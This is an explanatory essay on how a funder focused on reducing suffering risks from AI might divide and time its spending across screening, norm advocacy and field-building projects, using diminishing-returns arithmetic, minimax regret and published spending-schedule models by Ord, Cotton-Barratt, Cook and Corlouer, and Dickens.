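Returns rarely stay constant. A project hires the best people and tries the best ideas first, so its fifth million usually does less than its first. Suppose each project's effect grows with the square root of its spending, which means that four times the money does twice as much good. If the first $1 million averts v, then x million averts v × √x, and a little more money averts suffering at a rate of v ÷ (2√x). In the best split this rate is the same for every project, because otherwise the funder could do better by moving money. So √x has to be proportional to v, and each project's share to v²:

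4.2² : 3.8² : 3.6² = 17.6 : 14.4 : 13.0

That is about 39% for screening, 32% for norm advocacy and 29% for field building. With weights of 20/40/40, the totals are 3.2, 5.7 and 5.2, and the shares become 15%, 47% and 39% after rounding. The next table uses the original weights to show how the split depends on the rate of diminishing returns.

| Effect grows with | Screening | Norm advocacy | Field building |
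|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (constant returns) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spending to the power 0.9 | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| The square root of spending | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| The logarithm of spending | 36% | 33% | 31% |

Nobody has measured the returns to work on s-risks, so the funder can't know which row applies. But under the square-root rule, returns diminish so fast that the exact shares hardly matter. An equal three-way split does 99.8% as much good as the best one. If the funder chooses 39/32/29 and the right weights turn out to be 20/40/40, the split still does 96% as much good as the best split for those weights, while giving everything to screening would do only 38% as much.

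These shares apply to all the money each project gets, not just the funder's. Suppose other donors already give screening $3 million and the other two projects nothing. With the funder's own $3 million, the total is $6 million. Screening's ideal share of that is about $2.4 million, and it already has more. The funder should then give screening nothing, even though it ranks first, and give about $1.6 million to norm advocacy and $1.4 million to field building.

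A small budget can also be a reason not to split. A 29% share of $300,000 for field building is $87,000, which would pay for little more than one person at the Center for Reducing Suffering's costs. If a project needs three people before it achieves anything, the funder should choose fewer projects or find a partner.

### Minimax regret makes a different choice

A funder who doesn't trust the scenario weights can use minimax regret. A project's regret in a scenario is how much less it achieves than the best project for that scenario. The funder then picks the project whose largest regret is smallest.

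| Project | Regret if short | Regret if medium | Regret if long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Norm advocacy | 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Field building | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

In the long scenario, screening averts 1 and norm advocacy averts 10, so screening's regret is 9. The rule picks norm advocacy, whereas screening had the highest expected value.

Expected value is only a useful guide if the probability weights are meaningful. Minimax regret doesn't use them, so a scenario with a 1% chance counts as much as one with a 60% chance, but it still depends on the estimated effects and stakes. If the short scenario's stakes were more than about 1.6 times those of the others, norm advocacy's regret there would exceed 9, and screening would be the minimax regret choice.

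Adding a project that the funder would reject can also change which project the rule selects. Suppose someone proposes a fourth project that averts 10 in the short scenario and nothing in the other two. Norm advocacy's largest regret rises to 9.5, while screening's stays at 9. The new project's largest regret is 10, so the funder rejects it but switches from norm advocacy to screening, although neither of those two has changed.

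According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord thinks one mistake people make about AI timelines is choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact. The mistake is small here, since norm advocacy's total is only about 10% below screening's. Minimax regret is more useful as a warning about putting everything on one timeline. Even with constant returns, giving 38% to screening and 62% to norm advocacy cuts the largest regret to 3.4, well below that of any single project.

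### Which work to do first

The funder also has to decide when to spend. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argues that the best time depends on the kind of work. People see distant dangers poorly, so someone who spends a decade on a specific technical problem may later find that it was the wrong one, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness, and it favours doing specific work nearer the time of the danger.

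Other kinds of work are worth more if they come early. Correcting a field's direction sooner means less wasted work. People trained earlier can use their skills for more years, and early recruits to a movement have more time to recruit others. Some research also has to happen in stages, each depending on the one before, though Ord is least certain how much this matters. He guesses that specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work that produces growth could be worth ten times as much now as later.

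Those guesses were based on most of the danger being 25 to 35 years away. In the funder's short scenario, the danger is already close and there is little time to benefit from growth, so the same argument favours specific work now. Even on long timelines, Ord wants some early research, because it shows which dangers are credible and gives people a reason to join.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) quantifies Delaney's point that each person contributes more if AI comes soon. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so an extra unit of work raises that chance in proportion to 1 ÷ (total work). If the field's total spending will be $10 million by an early deadline but $100 million by a late one, an extra dollar raises the chance of success ten times as much in the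 early case.

His model compares AI within 20 years with AI 20 to 70 years away:

value of early-scenario work ÷ value of late-scenario work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × ratio of crowding

Relevance is how well today's work fits the problem people will face. Crowding is how much more total work the late problem will receive than the early one. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates, and the medians were 0.22 for likelihood, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for crowding, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable as work on the late one, even though the early scenario is less than a quarter as likely.

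In a second model, work done now attracts more work later, and only past work matters for crowding. The late problem had received about three times as much past work as the early one, so the ratio falls to 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. That makes work on the late scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt thinks the right answer lies between the two models. But the estimates varied enormously. In the first model, multiplying the lowest answers gives a ratio of 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

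The funder can use this argument to check the estimated effects in the worked example. If the estimate of 6 for screening in the short scenario already assumes that few others will have done the work, raising it because the short scenario is neglected would count the same advantage twice.

### How much a slow project loses

Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), estimates how much value a slow project loses because transformative AI might arrive before the project has an effect. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it stays their best option about half the time.

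A five-year project does worse under the funder's invented weights. It would finish too late in the short scenario, which has a weight of 40%, and in the first two of the medium scenario's nine years, which add about 9 percentage points. The project keeps 51% of its value, so it has to be about twice as good as a project that pays off at once. With weights of 20/40/40, it keeps 71%.

Ord thinks that governments and most academics prepare too little for AI arriving soon, while people who already work on AI risk may prepare too little for it arriving late. In the interview, Wiblin reports that Ord accepts the advantages of short-timeline work but rejects telling everyone to choose projects that pay off within a year or two. Ord would rather people specialise, so that together they prepare for both early and late arrival.

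### How fast to spend

Money the funder saves can grow, but it may come too late. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, put the historical return on American shares at about 8.5% a year. If h is the chance that a project's closing date passes during the coming year, a dollar saved for that year is worth

1.085 × (1 − h)

compared with a dollar spent now. Saving is better only if h is below about 7.8%. Spreading the short scenario's 40% evenly over three years gives about 13% for the first year, so the saved dollar is worth 94 cents. If the weight is 20%, it is worth just over a dollar.

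This leaves out diminishing returns within a year, which are a reason to spread spending out. Cook and Corlouer assume that research output grows with spending to the power 0.3. If so, a last-minute rush is very inefficient. Spending ten units in one year would produce about twice as much research as spending one unit, but spreading them evenly over ten years would produce ten times as much.

Their model, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, follows three stocks that change over time: money, research and influence over AI developers. In simplified form, their yearly changes are

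change in money = growth − spending on research − spending on influence

change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − losses as research goes out of date

change in influence = (spending on influence)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × price factor − losses as influence fades

Half of any influence disappears in just under three years, and influence becomes more expensive to buy as other groups compete for developers' attention. Cook and Corlouer assume that a dollar will eventually buy only 2% of the influence it bought in 2015.

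Research and influence combine into preparedness, and each can partly replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work does little at first, then a lot, then little again. The model searches for the spending schedule that maximises

the sum over years t of p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt)

where p(t) is the chance that AGI arrives in year t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if so, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year. The table gives the best average yearly spending for 2022–2030, as a share of capital. Where Cook and Corlouer report more than one figure, it shows the range.

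| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should collectively spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimate that people funding work on AI risk were spending at most 3%. The best schedule usually scores 5–15% higher than spending only the returns on the capital, but many other mistakes could cancel that gain.

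The S-shaped curve is why the hard case has both the highest rate and some of the lowest. Saving can't help much if AGI is close, but if it is far off, funders can save until they have enough to reach the steep part of the curve. In a separate simulation that varied nearly all the inputs at once, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. The best plan with one rate change used about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook warns that this simulation used few samples.

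### Why an earlier model recommended less

Dickens, whose model for comparing causes appeared earlier, also built a simpler model of when to spend. It assumes that making AGI safe takes a fixed but unknown amount of research. If funders have paid for enough of it when AGI arrives, the AGI is friendly, and otherwise everyone dies. The best spending rate in this model never goes above 5% of capital a year. If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan is to save while AGI is very unlikely, then spend about 3% a year near the median date. If the median is only ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that.

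Much of the gap comes from how each model values leftover money. In Dickens's model, funders can spend it on other good things once a friendly AGI exists, while in Cook and Corlouer's it has no value. It also had no value in an earlier draft of Dickens's model, where the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once.

The models also differ in how money becomes research. Dickens assumes that funders can buy any amount of research instantly, so waiting does little harm as long as they buy enough before AGI arrives. In Cook and Corlouer's model, rushed spending achieves little and influence gets more expensive every year. Both are reasons to start early. They also assume that funders' capital is growing by 20% a year, slowing to 8.5%, and faster growth raises the best spending rate in their model.

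For an s-risk funder, the value of leftover money depends on how long each intervention can make a difference. If AI objectives become permanently fixed in year 3, money left in year 4 does little to shape them. But if a campaign for digital minds can influence the law until year 20, leftover money keeps much of its value, and Dickens's assumption is closer to the truth.

### Objections to Cook and Corlouer's numbers

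The 2% discount rate covers catastrophes unrelated to AI and anything else that could make the work useless. At that rate, success in 2100 is worth 21% as much as success in 2022. One reader thought 2% was far too high for dangers other than AI. The estimates McAleese used for new technologies such as engineered viruses come to about 0.08% a year, 25 times lower. A lower rate would favour slower spending. At 0.5%, the low end of Cook's range, success in 2100 is worth 68% as much as success in 2022. The choice of rate matters mostly on long timelines, because even 2% a year reduces the value of success by only about 6% over three years.

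Cook and Corlouer built an alternative model in which funders build up skills, people and trust, then use them in a burst of direct work whose effect is immediate but soon fades. In every version, the largest burst begins after the modal date, the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive. One reader thought this was strange enough to seem like a reason to reject the model.

The result follows from the assumptions. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving falls by 5% in the year after the peak, while the community's resources grow by 20%. The product of the two is then 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 times what it was a year earlier, so a later burst does more expected good. But the growth rate is doubtful. Cook and Corlouer assume that these resources grow by 40% a year at first and 20% later. They also estimated the wealth of donors in effective altruism at $32.3 billion, more than half of which belonged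 to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month.

Another reader pointed out that a funder who controls all the money faces a different problem from one who must guess what others will do. If other donors will spend more on AI safety whenever one funder spends less, that funder's best plan may be to save. Cook replied that the project began with s-risk funding in mind, where there was essentially one large funder. The estimates also leave out the possibility that projects backfire, and a third reader suspected that funders might already have paid for every project that seemed good on balance.

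### Replace the old timelines and the old goal

The forecasts in the model are four years old. Cook and Corlouer cite a median AGI date of 2040 from the forecasting site Metaculus, which was then 18 years away, and their 2030 column was for AGI eight years away. Ord's median is now 12 years away, between those columns, while Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, sooner than any column covers. Newer forecasts therefore raise the best spending rate, probably into the 20–35% range for anyone who takes the shortest timelines seriously. Funders can enter new dates in the notebook Cook and Corlouer published.

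A funder who spends at a high rate commits much of the money early. With 8.5% annual growth, a $10 million fund shrinks to about $4 million in three years if the funder spends 35% a year, but grows to about $11 million if the funder spends 5%.

Neither model measures suffering. Cook and Corlouer's maximises the chance that AGI goes well, while Dickens's maximises the expected benefit from the money left after AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer say that "success" could mean preventing s-risks caused by AI, but redefining success isn't enough to make their model measure suffering. A downside-focused funder would replace Q(t) with E(t), the suffering expected if AGI arrives in year t, and find the schedule that minimises the weighted sum.

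E(t) wouldn't always fall as research grows. In the earlier near-miss example, going from little alignment research to a moderate amount doubled the chance of a near miss. Suppose the funder could reach only that moderate amount before the closing date. Spending fast to get there would score well in Cook and Corlouer's model, but it would do harm if near misses caused most of the suffering. Cook and Corlouer suggest adding near misses as a possible extension. The funder would also need to count work that prevents near misses separately from other alignment research.

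### People can't be saved up like money

Money can be saved for later years, but working hours can't. People can still invest their time by training or recruiting others. When a reader asked about labour, Dickens changed the model's inputs to assume that the field had 1% of the people it needed and that recruitment returned 20% a year. With a median AI arrival date of 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until then. Dickens wasn't sure the model suited the question, and the plan would be terrible if AI came in year 3.

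Skills matter more when allocating people than when allocating money. Suppose Ana could do 10 units of good a year in screening or 8 in norm advocacy, while Ben could do 3 or 6. If Ana does the screening and Ben the advocacy, they do 16 units between them, compared with 11 if they swap jobs and 13 if a funder ranks screening first and assigns them both to it. Ana is better at both jobs, but Ben has a comparative advantage in advocacy because he gives up less screening to do it.

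The s-risk field's early members joined because of their moral views, but some of the most promising projects require a detailed understanding of how developers train AI. One suffering-focused argument is that alignment researchers are therefore better placed to do these projects, even if s-risks aren't their main concern. They might spend part of their time looking for safeguards that would also prevent the worst outcomes, and be ready to act when they understand advanced systems better. A funder could pay for some of their time instead of training newcomers.

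What someone can achieve also depends on their position. An engineer at a leading AI company might get developers to adopt a test within months, which an outsider with the same skills couldn't do. That access may be of little use if another company takes the lead. Forethought advises funders and experienced researchers to focus on different dates, partly because of differences like these.

Changing jobs also takes time. Suppose someone does 5 units of good a year now and could do 8 a year after two years of training, during which they would do none. Over T years they would do 5T units by staying and 8 × (T − 2) by switching, so switching is better only if they have more than about 5.3 years. If the closing date is in year 3, staying does more good (15 units compared with 8), but if it is in year 12, switching does more (80 units compared with 60).

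Some moves between interventions are much easier. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* notes that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that could move to other problems if AI takes longer. A researcher who tests models for spite could probably test the next kind of model after a few months of study.

### Decide in advance what would change the split

Forecasts change often, so the funder should write down beforehand which events would change the budget and how. The funder can reuse the rule that produced the original split by changing the estimate that the event affects, recalculating the totals, and squaring them to get the new shares. The table applies this rule to four invented events, each starting from the original 39/32/29 split.

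| Event | Change to the estimates | New split: screening / norms / field building |
|---|---|---|
| A report twice as likely if the short scenario is true | Weights become 57/29/14 | 60 / 22 / 18 |
| 18 months pass without the forecast event | Weights become 25/50/25 | 25 / 38 / 36 |
| The leading AI company rejects the screening tests | Chance of adoption in the short scenario falls from 25% to 5% | 16 / 44 / 40 |
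| Critics find a 5% chance that screening backfires, doing five times the intended good in harm | Screening's total falls by 30% | 24 / 40 / 36 |

The funder needn't act on every change immediately. If the report in the first row came out, the old split would still do 98% as much good as the new one. After the company's refusal, it would do about 97% as much. Unless an event threatens to make a project useless or harmful, the funder can wait for the next six-monthly review and adjust by changing new grants instead of cancelling existing ones. This also spares grantees from hiring people after one forecast and dismissing them after the next.

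If screening seriously backfired, however, and did as much harm as the funder had expected it to do good, keeping the old split would lose 72% of what the other two projects could achieve with the whole budget. The funder should stop new payments to a project as soon as there is specific evidence that it may be increasing suffering, and resume them only if the recalculated total is positive.

The funder needs a separate trigger for changing how much it spends each year. On the simple calculation above, it should spend faster when the chance of a closing date passing in the next year rises above 7.8%, and can save more when the chance falls below that. The chance differs between projects, so a funder might spend its screening money quickly while saving some of its norm advocacy money for later.

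The funder can also keep a reserve for a clear warning that AGI is about to arrive, such as a company holding back a finished system because it isn't safe. Cook and Corlouer found that being able to spend 10% of the money in the last six months raised their measure of success by 36%, but this figure is unreliable because a reader found an error in that part of the model that makes the result depend on the units used for money. The reserve would be most useful if the funder had already agreed with particular researchers on how they would use it, because six months is too short to recruit and train a team.
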